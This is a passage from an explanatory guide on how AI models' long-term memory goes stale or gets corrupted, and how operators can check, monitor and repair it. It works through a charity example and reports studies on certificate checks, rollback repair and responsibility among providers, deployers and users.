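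0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

The model should therefore choose from a fixed list that includes "unknown", and the software should reject any other value. The record should keep the original text and the name of the model that converted it. Staff should personally compare all 30 rules and every promise, allergy and payment address with the originals.

A random sample is enough for less important records. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that a sample of n records contains no errors is about

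(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the converted records are wrong, a random sample of 60 has less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. If 2% are wrong, the chance is about 30%, so a clean sample can't rule out a few errors. Staff should also sample each writer's records separately, because the converter may make many more errors with one writer's style than with another's. If they find an error, they should search the whole store for the same pattern before correcting the single record.

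The charity has to keep the conversion script for as long as it keeps any snapshot from before the change. It keeps monthly snapshots for a year, and the older ones contain only the old label. If staff restore one of those in the autumn, they have to run the conversion before the assistant starts work, or the 30 rules will disappear again.

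## Checking a record before acting on it

A record can survive every outage, migration and conversion and still be wrong if the facts change and the memory store isn't updated. Suppose the charity's supplier changes its payment address in May. The bookkeeper updates the accounting system, but nobody tells the assistant. The old record still passes its checksum, and its "valid to" field is still empty. When the director asks the assistant to pay an invoice in June, the assistant retrieves that record and sends the money to the old address.

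The assistant could have prevented this by reading the address in the accounting system before paying. Few memory systems include such a step. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found 87 works that touch on validating records, but most only filter search results.

### The same task in two worlds

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) measures how much harm unannounced changes do and how much of that harm checking prevents. Its benchmark, StaleWorld, has 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, messages, email, notes and files. Some tasks require an answer, such as which song the user has played most, and others require an action, such as sending money to the person with a given phone number.

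The assistant attempts each task six times. Between attempts, it keeps its memory, but the researchers reset the apps. In the stable version, the data is the same for all six attempts. In the changed version, the researchers alter the data after the third attempt, without telling the assistant, so that the right answer or recipient is different. For example, they might assign the phone number to another contact.

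The stable version is there because scores can move for other reasons. The assistant may improve with practice, and some tasks are hard with or without a change. Both versions share these influences, so subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the change:

effect = (later − earlier score in the changed world) − (later − earlier score in the stable world)

"Earlier" means the first three attempts and "later" the last three. With an ordinary memory that retrieves past results by similarity, the score fell from 78.4% to 18.4% in the changed world, a loss of 60.0 points. In the stable world it rose from 78.6% to 83.4%, a gain of 4.8 points. The effect of the change, measured against the stable world, was therefore −64.8 points, somewhat worse than the 60.0-point loss alone.

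The table gives the scores on the last three attempts at the 700 tasks that the researchers built their main checking method to cover. The last column counts actions on the wrong target in 849 attempts at tasks that required an action.

| Memory | Stable world | Changed world | Wrong-target actions after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
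| Checked against live data | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

Ordinary memory was the best choice until something changed, and by far the worst after that. The assistant's wrong actions when using it included payments to outdated recipients and texts to reassigned numbers. On questions it had answered correctly before the change, the assistant gave the outdated answer all 1,260 times.

Completion rates alone would not have revealed the wrong payments. On the action tasks after the change, the assistant completed 43.3% with ordinary memory, 40.6% with checked memory and 37.1% with no memory, because even partly outdated hints helped it finish within its step limit. An operator who compared only these rates would choose ordinary memory, even though it led to the 143 wrong actions.

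The researchers always changed a fact that the task depended on, so the results show the effect of a relevant change, not how often one occurs. The main runs used only one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B. On a second model from the same family, which uses far fewer of its parameters at a time, ordinary memory fell from 49.7% to 9.0% and checked memory from 49.3% to 38.0%. That model took 18 wrong-target actions even with checked memory and 19 with no memory, so checking removes errors caused by old records but not the model's own mistakes.

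### How a certificate works

Ren and Zhang attach a certificate to each saved result. It lists the facts that the result depends on, together with the look-up that produced each one. For the supplier's payment address, the procedure would go like this:

1. The assistant solves the task once without memory. It finds the supplier in the accounting system, reads the payment address and pays.
2. The software saves the address with its certificate, which contains two look-ups and their results: the supplier's name leads to supplier number 118, and number 118 leads to the payment address. It leaves out the supplier's phone number and past invoices, because the payment doesn't depend on them.
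3. Before the next payment, the software checks that the saved address follows from the values in the certificate. If the two differ, it rejects the record without looking anything up.
4. The software repeats both look-ups in the live accounting system. These can only read data, and they don't need a language model.
5. If every value is the same as before, the assistant uses the saved address. It still has to make the payment, because the certificate confirms where the money should go and not that anyone has sent it.
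6. If any value differs, the software rejects the record and the assistant solves the task from the beginning. If it succeeds, the software saves the new result with a new certificate.

In symbols, a certificate is a set of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a look-up and v is the value it returned when the software saved the record. In the current world W, the record is valid if

fⱼ(W) = vⱼ for every j

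In June the second look-up returns the new address, so the software rejects the record at step 6 and the payment goes to the right place.

On the first attempt after a change, the checks rejected all 537 certificates that the change had invalidated. None of the 4,615 records that passed a check was out of date. When the researchers removed only the live look-ups, the first-attempt score fell from 65.7% to 8.0%, and the number of wrong-target actions rose from 1 to 111.

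Leaving irrelevant facts out of a check matters as much as including the relevant ones. Ren and Zhang also changed data that didn't affect the task, such as the play counts of other songs, and none of 3,271 checks raised a false alarm. In a separate simulation, checks that included facts the answer didn't depend on rejected 41.3% of valid answers to one type of question. An accounting system changes every day, so a check on the whole system would reject the supplier's address every day, even if the address stayed the same.

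### What the checks miss

The researchers wrote the main checks by hand for each family of tasks, but these did not cover the remaining 87 tasks. For those, they had the model write its own read-only check after solving each task, and discarded any check that tried to change data, ran too long or looked up too little. This produced usable checks for 54 of the 87 tasks. The checks rejected 34 of 37 invalid records on the first attempt after the change, and missed the other three because they overlooked a secondary condition. The assistant succeeded about as often with memory as without it (55.9% against 55.2%), at 23% lower cost. The model can therefore write its own checks, but this is less reliable than the results for the 700 tasks suggest.

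Rankings are a second weak point. To confirm which song is the most played, the certificate stores the list of songs in the collection and the play counts of the top three. If the tenth-ranked song overtakes them all, those three counts stay the same and the check passes. Ren and Zhang produced 18 such changes, and the short check missed every one. Reading the whole collection detected all 18 but took an average of 27.6 look-ups instead of 8.8. A charity that asks its assistant for its five largest donors has the same problem, because a new top donor may come from outside the group that the certificate covers.

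When a total depends on many items, checking every item can take as much work as recalculating the total, so the assistant may as well recalculate it each time.

A check can also pass an outdated record if the source it uses is out of date. If the supplier announced its new address by email and the bookkeeper hasn't entered it yet, the accounting system still contains the old one and the certificate passes. Some facts, like whether the director still wants to see letters to donors, aren't in any system.

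### Trust, check or redo

Ren and Zhang treat the use of a record as a choice among trusting it, checking it and solving the task again. Let p be the chance that the record has changed, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a check and S the cost of solving the task from the beginning. If checks detect every change and redoing always succeeds, the expected costs are:

trust = p × L

check = c + p × S

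redo = S

Suppose redoing the work takes 10 units of effort, checking the record takes 1, an error wastes 50, and there is a 10% chance that the record has changed. Trusting the record without checking then wastes 0.1 × 50 = 5 units on average. Checking takes 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, because the assistant always does the check and has to redo the work one time in ten. Redoing the work every time takes 10, so checking is the best of the three options.

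Checking beats trusting when c + pS is less than pL, which means

p > c / (L − S) = 1 / (50 − 10) = 2.5%

It also beats redoing until the chance of change reaches 90%. The threshold depends heavily on what an error costs:

| Cost of an error | Example | Check if the chance of change exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A wrong detail in a draft that staff will review | Never worth checking |
| 20 | A wrong date in an answer to a colleague | 10% |
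| 50 | A week's work planned around the wrong deadline | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | A large payment that the charity can't get back | 0.1% |

In the first row, correcting the error afterwards takes less work than redoing the task, so the assistant should use the record without checking it. In the last row, the assistant should check before almost every payment. The same record can fall into different rows depending on its use. If the director only asks what address the charity has for the supplier, a wrong answer may do little harm, but a payment based on it could cost the charity a lot.

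The assistant can estimate p roughly from a record's age. If 1% of suppliers change their payment address each month, the chance that a given address has changed after t months is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which passes 2.5% in the third month. With an error cost of 50, the assistant could trust the address for two months and check it after that. With an error cost of 1,000, it would need to check even a month-old address.

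A simpler policy is to discard every record after a fixed period. Ren and Zhang tested three such periods, with ten attempts at each of 49 tasks and changes occurring at irregular times. After a relevant change, the assistant succeeded in 65.8% to 70.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for a version of certificate memory that also shows the model which values have changed. The shortest period also made the assistant repeat a lot of work unnecessarily. When only unrelated data had changed, the assistant averaged about seven model calls per attempt with that period and fewer than one with certificate memory.

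The calculation changes if checks can miss something. If a check overlooks a share m of changes, its expected cost becomes

check = c + p(1 − m)S + pmL

With an error cost of 1,000, a 10% chance of change and a check that misses one change in ten, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.9, which is more than the 10 for redoing the work. So a partial check isn't enough for actions where an error would do the most harm. The assistant without memory, which had to redo the work, still failed in 31.1% of attempts after a change, but usually by running out of steps, which is safer than paying the wrong account.

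### Which records an assistant chooses to check

An assistant with many records and little time has to decide which to check, and models choose badly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave models six short memories about a business and let them open the sources of two before making a decision. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. Any model that opened that memory's source would have seen that a newer record had withdrawn the ban.

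In the main run, six models opened that source in only 20.1% of cases. When the researcher replaced both the ban and the reported loss of customers with neutral statements, they opened it in 66.9%. Models are apparently less likely to check a rule that looks settled. In 77.3% of the cases where the ban no longer applied, the models still followed it.

Using one of the two checks on the critical memory raised the number of correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150, but that required knowing in advance which memory was critical. In a later test, Nakayashiki instead gave the models a general instruction to prefer checking memories that set a limit on one of the options, and correct decisions rose from 16 to all 150. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory made no clear difference.

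The instruction led the models to the right record because the outdated ban concerned the most tempting option. In another store, the same instruction might lead them to check rules that are still valid. The problem also shrank as the models got more checks. With four checks for six memories, they opened the critical source in 88.7% of cases.

Operators can tie checks to actions instead of relying on the model to decide when to check. For example, the charity's payment tool could refuse to send money until the software has compared the address with the accounting system. This also requires fewer checks because the software, like StateWise, looks only at records that affect the action.

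### Products that check at the time of use

The clearest deployed example is the memory in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot saves each fact about a project with citations to the lines of code that support it. In one example, the fact is that a version number must match in three files, and the citations give the line in each file. Before using the fact, Copilot reads those lines. If they contradict the fact or no longer exist, its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. If they still support the fact and it proves useful, Copilot can save it again with a new date.

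GitHub considered running a background service to keep all memories up to date, but judged it too complex and expensive at its scale. Checking a memory when it is used takes a few reads and caused no significant delay in GitHub's tests. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), the feature has been on for individual subscribers to those plans since March 2026 unless they opt out.

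GitHub tested the checks by planting false facts with citations to irrelevant or missing code. It reports that Copilot found the contradictions in all test cases, but doesn't say how many there were. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. These results show that memory with checks is better than no memory. GitHub published no comparison with unchecked memory, so how much the checks contributed is unknown.

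GitHub's documentation says that Copilot uses only validated facts, but GitHub's engineering account describes the check as an instruction to the model. A model can skip an instruction, whereas Ren and Zhang's software runs the check itself. Citations can also be incomplete. If a developer adds a fourth file that needs the same version number, the three cited lines still support the old fact, which omits the new file.

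Other assistants leave more to the model's judgment. In February 2026, Andi Liu added a rule to the code of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and a copy of the code called *Agent IDE* preserves the change. Under this rule, Codex weighs the risk that a fact has changed against the effort of verifying it. The rule distinguishes facts that are easy to verify from older memories that Codex may use if it shows where they came from. When a stored detail turns out to be outdated, Codex must correct the memory as well as its answer. In a note, Liu mentions tests of outdated memories but gives no results.

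LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, the default memory instructions in a toolkit for building agents, tells the model that memory may be outdated and that it should prefer the user's message and verified evidence. That helps once something contradicts the record, but in the supplier's case nothing does until someone opens the accounting system.

Claude Code avoids part of the problem by saving less. According to Anthropic's documentation, it skips anything it can work out from the code, such as file locations, and keeps things like preferences, corrections and deadlines. It also adds the time of writing to each note so that the model can tell how old the note is. The charity could likewise save only the supplier's number and look up the payment address each time, so that there is no saved copy to go out of date.

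### Records that only a person can confirm

Preferences and intentions have no line of code or database entry to check them against. GitHub's documentation says Copilot checks facts about a project against the code, but for a user's preferences it "uses its best judgment". Copilot also deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. That suits coding habits, but a commitment that comes up once a month could be deleted before its next use, since most months are longer than 28 days.

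A model's judgment about such records is a weak safeguard. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier statement obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg months later. The researchers then ask whether the user still cycles to work, ask for a bicycle maintenance plan as though they did, or ask for a commuting plan without mentioning either fact. The best system in their main comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of these questions correctly. Newer models may do better, but in these tests the evidence was in the conversation history, and no model can infer an injury that the user never mentions.

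That leaves asking the user. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The earlier calculation can make this more precise. If a question costs the user a, it is worth asking when

p × L > a

Suppose a question takes up 2 units of the director's time and attention. If there is a 10% chance that the director no longer likes short emails, and a wrong guess would do 3 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.3 and the assistant shouldn't ask. It should ask about its permission to write to donors freely if there is a 30% chance that the permission covered only the spring appeal and a mistake would do 50 units of harm, because the expected harm is then 15.

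Asking the director to confirm every record quickly becomes a burden. With 200 records, each confirmed once a month, the director would face about ten questions every working day, and approving one out of habit could mark an outdated record as recently confirmed. If the director approves half the records without reading them, asking prevents only half the expected loss.

The best time to ask about a record is just before an action that depends on it and is hard to undo, or when something in the conversation suggests a change. If the director mentions that a new fundraising manager handles donors, the assistant should ask who approves letters now. The question should include the old instruction and its date so the director can recognise it. The software then saves the answer with the date it was confirmed, so the assistant doesn't have to ask again the following week.

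Some questions about a record are easier to answer when the assistant first saves it, while the user still has the context in mind. In May 2026, GitHub changed the permission request that Copilot shows before saving a memory. The request now states whether the entry is a personal preference or a fact that everyone on the project will share, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

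For the charity's six records, the checks could be:

| Record | Where to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grant deadline | The funder's website | Before planning work around it |
| Colleague's allergy | The colleague | Before dropping or relaxing any precaution |
| "Ask before writing to donors" | The director | When responsibilities for donors change |
| Monthly report | The scheduler for the job, the director for whether it is still wanted | At the yearly review |
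| Supplier's payment address | The accounting system, or the supplier if the two disagree | Before every payment |
| Calendar procedure | The tool's current version and a test booking | When the version changes |

The assistant also needs a default for when nobody answers. A restriction should stay in force until the user withdraws it, an old permission should lapse unless the user confirms it, and a payment should wait. Keeping an outdated restriction causes problems too, as the withdrawn ban on discounts showed. But if the assistant holds back a letter to a donor unnecessarily, the director can still send it the next day.

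## Finding damage and repairing it

Checking records before important actions protects only those actions. Other damage can stay in the memory store for weeks, so an operator also has to look for it while the assistant is running.

Software tests alone are unlikely to be enough to find damage. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and kept more than 1,100 notes. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problem. People caught about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output. The system's 4,286 tests caught almost none, partly because Wu counted only failures that had got past them.

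### Six signs of damage

| Sign | Damage it reveals | Damage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record count falls or stops growing | Records lost in bulk, or a writer that no longer saves | Corrupted and stale records, and losses that new records offset |
| Failed writes | Records that the database rejected | Writes that never started, or that the software wrongly reported as successful |
| Unexpected empty results | An emptied store, a missing index or a renamed field | Searches that return the wrong records |
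| Wrong answers to fixed test questions | Loss, corruption or failed retrieval of the records tested | Damage to any record without a question |
| Differences from the last snapshot | Records that have changed or disappeared since then | Older damage, and facts that have changed only in the outside world |
| Users repeating themselves | Rules and facts the assistant no longer uses, whatever the cause | Anything users haven't noticed |

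The record count is the easiest to monitor. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that at IBM, one part of the software behind an assistant called CUGA never called the function that saves memories, but no error appeared. The team ran a 50-task evaluation, found no significant benefit from memory, and only afterwards discovered that the store had never grown. In a later test with the fault repaired, memory raised the share of tasks completed by the model GLM-5.3-Flash from 87.8% to 93.2%.

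A count can also be wrong. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), a paper on training a model to write memories, describes a function that was meant to read every record but stopped at a page limit, so the count stopped rising. In the same project, the software saved failed writes as empty and marked them complete. An operator should compare the number of attempted writes with the number of new records, and occasionally reopen the saved store and look up a known record.

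A count of failed writes won't reveal a script that never ran. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a system Helwig built for a long software project, in which every memory script logs each run before doing its work. If a script stops running, the next session's health check detects the missing entries. The check runs eleven fixed tests, including whether the stored material is recent and has embeddings, and no model judges the results. In about two months the log recorded 78,933 runs and 85 failures, with all but one of the failures in the first three weeks. The log would miss a crash that happened before the entry was written, or a failure of the log itself. Helwig also reports on only one project, with help from the AI assistant that uses the system.

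An empty search result can mean that nothing is there or that the software couldn't look. In Wu's longest failure, the operating system blocked a backup for 60 days. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty output looked normal. Software should therefore record "access denied" separately from "nothing found". Du suggests watching for searches that repeatedly return nothing and for records that the assistant never reads. But a search that returns something may still be faulty. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) points out that the part of a memory system that learns which records to prefer can do nothing for months while the search still returns plausible records.

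Asking the assistant fixed test questions checks the whole path from the store to the answer. The charity could ask a few every morning from its 20-question migration check, as long as someone updates the expected answers when the facts change. Comparing the store with a snapshot covers every record, but many of the differences it finds will be legitimate changes. Staff could review the differences as they would after a format conversion, checking all of those in critical records and a sample of the rest.

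When the director types the donor rule a second time, the assistant has probably lost it or stopped applying it. If the rule is still in the store, the assistant is failing to retrieve or use it. Software can flag new messages that closely match an existing rule, but some users will give up without repeating themselves, so Wu sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as a user would.

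An alarm may itself have stopped working. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had run no code for months and had passed every time. An operator can test an alarm by deliberately causing the fault, for example by deleting a rule from a test copy of the store, and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### How one wrong record spreads

Suppose the charity is planning an away day. On Monday the writer confuses two people and changes the colleague's recorded allergy from peanuts to shellfish. On Tuesday the assistant uses that record to plan a lunch without prawns but with chicken satay. The director approves the menu and the assistant sends the order to a caterer. On Wednesday the assistant saves a preference, "The team likes the satay lunch for away days". On Thursday the colleague sees the menu and objects, and staff correct the allergy record.

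The menu, the order and the saved preference have not changed. The preference mentions neither the colleague nor shellfish, so a search of the store for the wrong entry won't find it. If the director asks for "the usual lunch" in the autumn, the assistant may order satay again. The corrected allergy record would prevent this only if the assistant also retrieved it and noticed the conflict.

Errors can spread this way because memory systems write new records with old ones as part of the input. In a test run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the memory system derived 967 records from 2,795 messages. Ding and colleagues find that deletion in published systems usually leaves such derived records in place.

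Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in conversations that a model then summarised. After deleting a code from the original conversation, they could still recover it from the summary in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as when they deleted nothing. Deleting the summary, rewriting it from the cleaned conversation, or blanking out the code in it reduced the recovery rate to zero. The deletion test used only 50 conversations, and a random code is much easier to find than a preference that never mentions the original error.

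In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti. They deleted or corrected a source record, or changed a tool that a stored procedure relied on. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the assistant.

Their own procedure first withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to use only after it passes a check. This left no affected item available, a result that is guaranteed if the system has recorded every link between items. But the procedure also loses memory. In the tests with tools, even attempting every possible repair restored only 25% to 49% of the items considered for rebuilding.

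### Dependency-guided rollback

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a more selective repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their method, dependency-guided rollback, starts after an assistant has given a wrong answer and someone has identified the faulty record. In one of their cases, a customer-support assistant had a correct summary of an order with a 30-day refund window. An update changed this to 45 days, and the assistant gave the customer the wrong figure. The repair has five steps:

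1. Build a graph of what depended on what. The software links each record, claim, plan, tool call and answer to the material it drew on, using logs made while the assistant was working. The fact that one step came after another doesn't count as a dependency.
2. Follow the graph from the fault. The software goes back to the update that produced the wrong summary, then forward to everything that used the result. In the refund case it reached 21 items.
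3. Keep what has independent support. A claim can stay if it also rests on unaffected evidence, such as a tool's result. Four later records in the refund case stayed for this reason.
4. Remove or quarantine the rest. The software deletes the faulty record and marks unsupported claims and answers as invalid. It quarantines an unsupported record that repeats a specific fact from the faulty one, which means that investigators can still read it but the assistant can't.
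5. Rerun only what the answer needs. The software repeats the faulty update and the steps that lead to the final answer, in their original order. The new summary and the new answer both give 30 days.

Sometimes the rerun has to include a tool call. In a shopping case, a false price in memory made the cheapest store look expensive. Deleting the price wasn't enough. The assistant found the right store only after repeating the price comparison.

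Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In the strongest alternative, a model read the failed run and planned the repair. The researchers checked whether an error came back by loading the repaired store into a fresh session and asking the last question again.

| Repair | Answers corrected | Corrected answers that went wrong again | Model calls per case |
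|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Repair planned by a model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rollback that reruns every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| Emptying the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |

Rollback corrected more answers than the model-planned repair and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but its corrections lasted less often. The share of cases with a lasting correction is roughly

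answers corrected × (1 − share that went wrong again)

This gives 0.853 × 0.734 ≈ 63% for rollback and 0.773 × 0.879 ≈ 68% for the model-planned repair. Rerunning every step reaches about 78% but takes more than four times as many model calls as rollback. An operator who needs one correct answer now would choose rollback, but planning to keep using the store is a reason to rerun more steps.

The errors return because rollback repeats only the steps that the current answer needs. It cancels other affected steps without redoing them, including some that would have saved records for later sessions. The problem was worst with stale records, where 78.1% of the corrected answers went wrong again. In those cases an earlier update had failed, so the store contained only the old value. The answers probably went wrong again because the repair could use the earlier conversation, whereas the fresh session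 had only the store.

The gap may also be specific to GPT-4o, an old model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, 9.1% of rollback's corrections failed when reused, compared with 10.8% for the model-planned repair. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. Both methods corrected fewer answers with these models than with GPT-4o. The researchers ran each test only once.

### What rollback can miss

The test for independent support is lenient because a plan passes if it has a single unaffected source, even one that supports only part of the plan. The charity's menu plan would pass if it also relied on a correct record of the lunch budget, although the budget has nothing to do with peanuts.

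The satay preference would probably survive too. It goes back to the director's approval, which counts as trusted support, and it contains none of the details the software looks for when deciding what to quarantine, such as a number or date copied from the faulty record. The 150 cases offer little evidence about records like this one. Of 143 derived records the software examined, 141 had other support, and it quarantined none. For allergies and payments, staff should therefore review everything the graph reaches from the fault, including items the software would keep.

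The method also assumes that someone has already found the faulty record and that the system has recorded provenance completely. One missing link can hide everything that comes after it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links in their own tests, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

Provenance records are likely to have gaps in practice. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of IBM's software silently dropped provenance when it merged records, because it copied only a fixed list of fields. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the sources a writer cites for a record may cover only part of its history. Staff should therefore also search the text for names and values from the faulty record, and check everything the assistant saved in sessions that used it.

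### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the charity loses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Everything saved since the snapshot, including sound records | The damage is widespread, and there is a recent snapshot from before it began |
| Repair selectively | Few sound records, but some effects of the fault may remain | The faults are few and known, and provenance is good |
| Rebuild from raw history | Time, money and any detail that the writer leaves out | Many notes or records are damaged, but the history is complete |
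| Start empty | Every fact, preference, rule and promise | There is no sound copy, or the store contains little worth keeping |

Selective repair is the best choice in the allergy case because the fault affected one record, one menu, one order and one preference. If the assistant saves 40 records a day, restoring Sunday night's snapshot on Thursday morning would remove about 120 records saved since then, most of them sound. If a faulty script had changed hundreds of records on Monday, restoring the snapshot would be safer than searching for them all. Staff could then recover most of the newer records from the separately stored messages.

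Rebuilding an assistant's memory from raw history can bring an error back. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which an assistant acts on a wrong rule and a model then derives the same rule again from the log of those actions. In the paper's experiments, earlier errors were associated with later ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

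The charity's raw history still contains the approved satay menu, so a new writer could reasonably save the same preference again. Staff should add a dated correction next to that exchange and check that the writer receives both. In the earlier experiment on tidied histories, leaving the error visible with a clear correction worked better than rewriting the history to hide it.

A rebuild may also be impossible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that some organisations can't lawfully or safely keep complete histories. Even where they can, the cost and quality of a rebuild depend on the model that does it, as the migration experiments showed.

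Starting with an empty store corrected the fewest answers of the four methods in the results table and destroyed every good memory. Staff would have to re-enter the donor rule, the peanut allergy and the promise of a monthly report before the charity's assistant resumed work.

### What to do when damage is found

If someone could get hurt, warn that person first. In the allergy case, staff should call the caterer and tell the colleague before they start repairing the store. After that, the order is:

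1. Stop writes to the store, and pause scheduled jobs, payments and outgoing messages that may depend on the damaged records. Block the assistant from reading those records too, because stopping writes alone lets it keep acting on them. If staff can't tell which records are affected, they should pause the assistant completely.
2. Preserve the damaged state. Copy the records, index, settings and logs to a separate place before changing anything. Suspend the automatic deletion of old snapshots and versions as well, or the last sound copy may expire during the investigation.
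3. Find the first bad write. Version history is the quickest route if the store has it. Otherwise, staff can test the middle snapshot, discard the half that can't contain the start of the damage, and repeat. With 14 nightly snapshots this takes at most four tests, provided that the damage persisted once it had begun. The logs for that day should then identify the write.
4. Choose a repair from the four options above, based on how far the damage spread and which sound copies exist. After restoring a snapshot, reapply any deletions and format changes made since.
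5. Test the repair on a copy that can't send messages or make payments. Ask the question that exposed the fault, then ask it again in a new session. Also try requests that could bring up a derived record, such as "order the usual lunch". Checking the format alone isn't enough, since in the tests by Zhao and colleagues it wrongly passed 88.6% of faulty repairs.
6. List outside actions that a repair of the store can't undo. These include emails, payments, bookings and changes in other systems since the first bad write. Take the list from the logs of each tool, because the assistant's own account may be wrong. For each action, decide whether to cancel it, correct it or accept it.
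7. Tell the people affected what was wrong, between which dates, what the assistant did as a result and what they need to check. Include those who received wrong information but haven't complained.

The third step depends on logs made before anything went wrong. Microsoft recommends logging each time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, along with the source, the time and the identity responsible. Du says developers should be able to rerun a failed request with different memory contents. Staff could then request the lunch menu again with the allergy record corrected and check whether the new menu still includes satay.

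The incident also has causes beyond the bad write. Wu separates what triggered a failure, what spread it and what concealed it, and found that failures recurred when a repair dealt only with the trigger. In the charity's case, the trigger was a writer that mixed up two people. The error spread because the assistant saved a preference without noting which menu and allergy record it was based on. It stayed hidden because nobody received an alert when the allergy changed.

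Before writes to memory resume, staff should add a check for the fault they have just repaired. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. The charity could set the software to hold any change to an allergy record until the colleague confirms it, then test the hold by trying to change peanuts to shellfish in a test copy.

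## Who is responsible for keeping memory sound

Most of the checks and repairs described so far need access that only one party has. The charity can hold a change to an allergy record until the colleague confirms it, but it can't recover a file from its provider's servers, and the colleague can do neither. Four parties affect an assistant's memory: the provider of the model or memory service, the business or developer that deploys the assistant, the user, and the assistant itself. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT. The charity deploys an assistant that runs on another company's model, and the charity's director and staff are the users.

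### What each party controls

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its servers, logs and planned updates, but rarely whether a record is true | The model, the embedding model and the storage software | Stored data, if it keeps backups |
| Deployer | The records, the index, the prompts and the model versions in use | What the assistant saves, the schema, and which actions need approval | The store from a snapshot, or notes from the raw history |
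| User | The facts themselves, the assistant's replies, and whatever part of memory the product displays | Entries that the product lets users edit | Whatever they have copied or still remember |
| Assistant | The text in its context window and the results of its tools | Records that its tools let it write | Only versions that its tools can reach |

A sensible starting point is to give each duty to the party that can most easily prevent or repair the damage. The provider should then test updates on old records, announce changes in advance, keep backups, and tell customers whether missing data still exists, which only the provider can find out. The deployer has the most duties because it decides where rules are stored, when to take snapshots and how to run a migration. Users know when a supplier has moved or a permission has ended, so they should state their rules clearly and report changes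 and mistakes.

An assistant can't compensate anyone, so its "duty" is a standard of conduct that the provider trains for and the deployer tests. The assistant should report accurately what it found in its records, and it shouldn't say it has saved a rule until the software confirms the save.

The assistant is also responsible only for what it can see. In Shen's example of an approval that has since changed, a more capable model wouldn't help, because only the software around it can supply the missing date and status.

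A serious objection to basing duties on control is that a party could escape a duty by giving up control. A developer who keeps no old versions, for example, can't restore one and so would have no duty to. Duties should therefore depend on the control a party could reasonably have had, and a developer who chose not to keep old versions should answer for that choice.

Control can also depend on information someone else holds. Shen notes that a new model may give stored records more or less weight than the old one did, even though no record has changed. The deployer can test for this, but the provider is better placed to know beforehand. Shen proposes a written contract between the model and the surrounding software. Besides the rules on validity and conflicting sources mentioned earlier, it would require the model to return its conclusions with their sources and any uncertainty.

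### Three failures, three answers

**A provider's faulty update.** Suppose the charity rents its memory store from an outside service, which installs an update that drops the expiry date from every record it re-saves. The permission to write to donors during the spring appeal loses its end date, so in June the assistant writes to 40 donors without asking.

The provider is responsible, because only the provider knew about the update and could have tried it on old records first. It should restore the dates and tell the charity which records changed and when. The charity's responsibility grows once it receives that warning, so if it leaves the assistant running and another 20 letters go out, those are the charity's fault. The assistant has a small part too. If the schema requires an end date on every permission, the assistant can see that one is missing and should ask before relying on that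 record.

The charity's developer re-embeds 100 of the 200 records with a new model, points all searches at that model, and goes on leave with the migration half finished. The donor rule is among the 100 records not yet re-embedded, so searches stop finding it.

The deployer is responsible here. Both embedding models work as their makers describe. The director has no way to detect the fault because the rule still appears in the list of records, and the assistant receives other records and no error. The provider would share the blame only if it had withdrawn the old model with too little notice for anyone to finish the change in time. If the developer is an outside contractor, the charity still answers to its donors and can take the matter up with the contractor.

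The director gives a rule once, in conversation, by typing "ask before writing to donors". The assistant agrees, but compaction removes the rule. Responsibility is harder to assign in this case because all four parties had some control.

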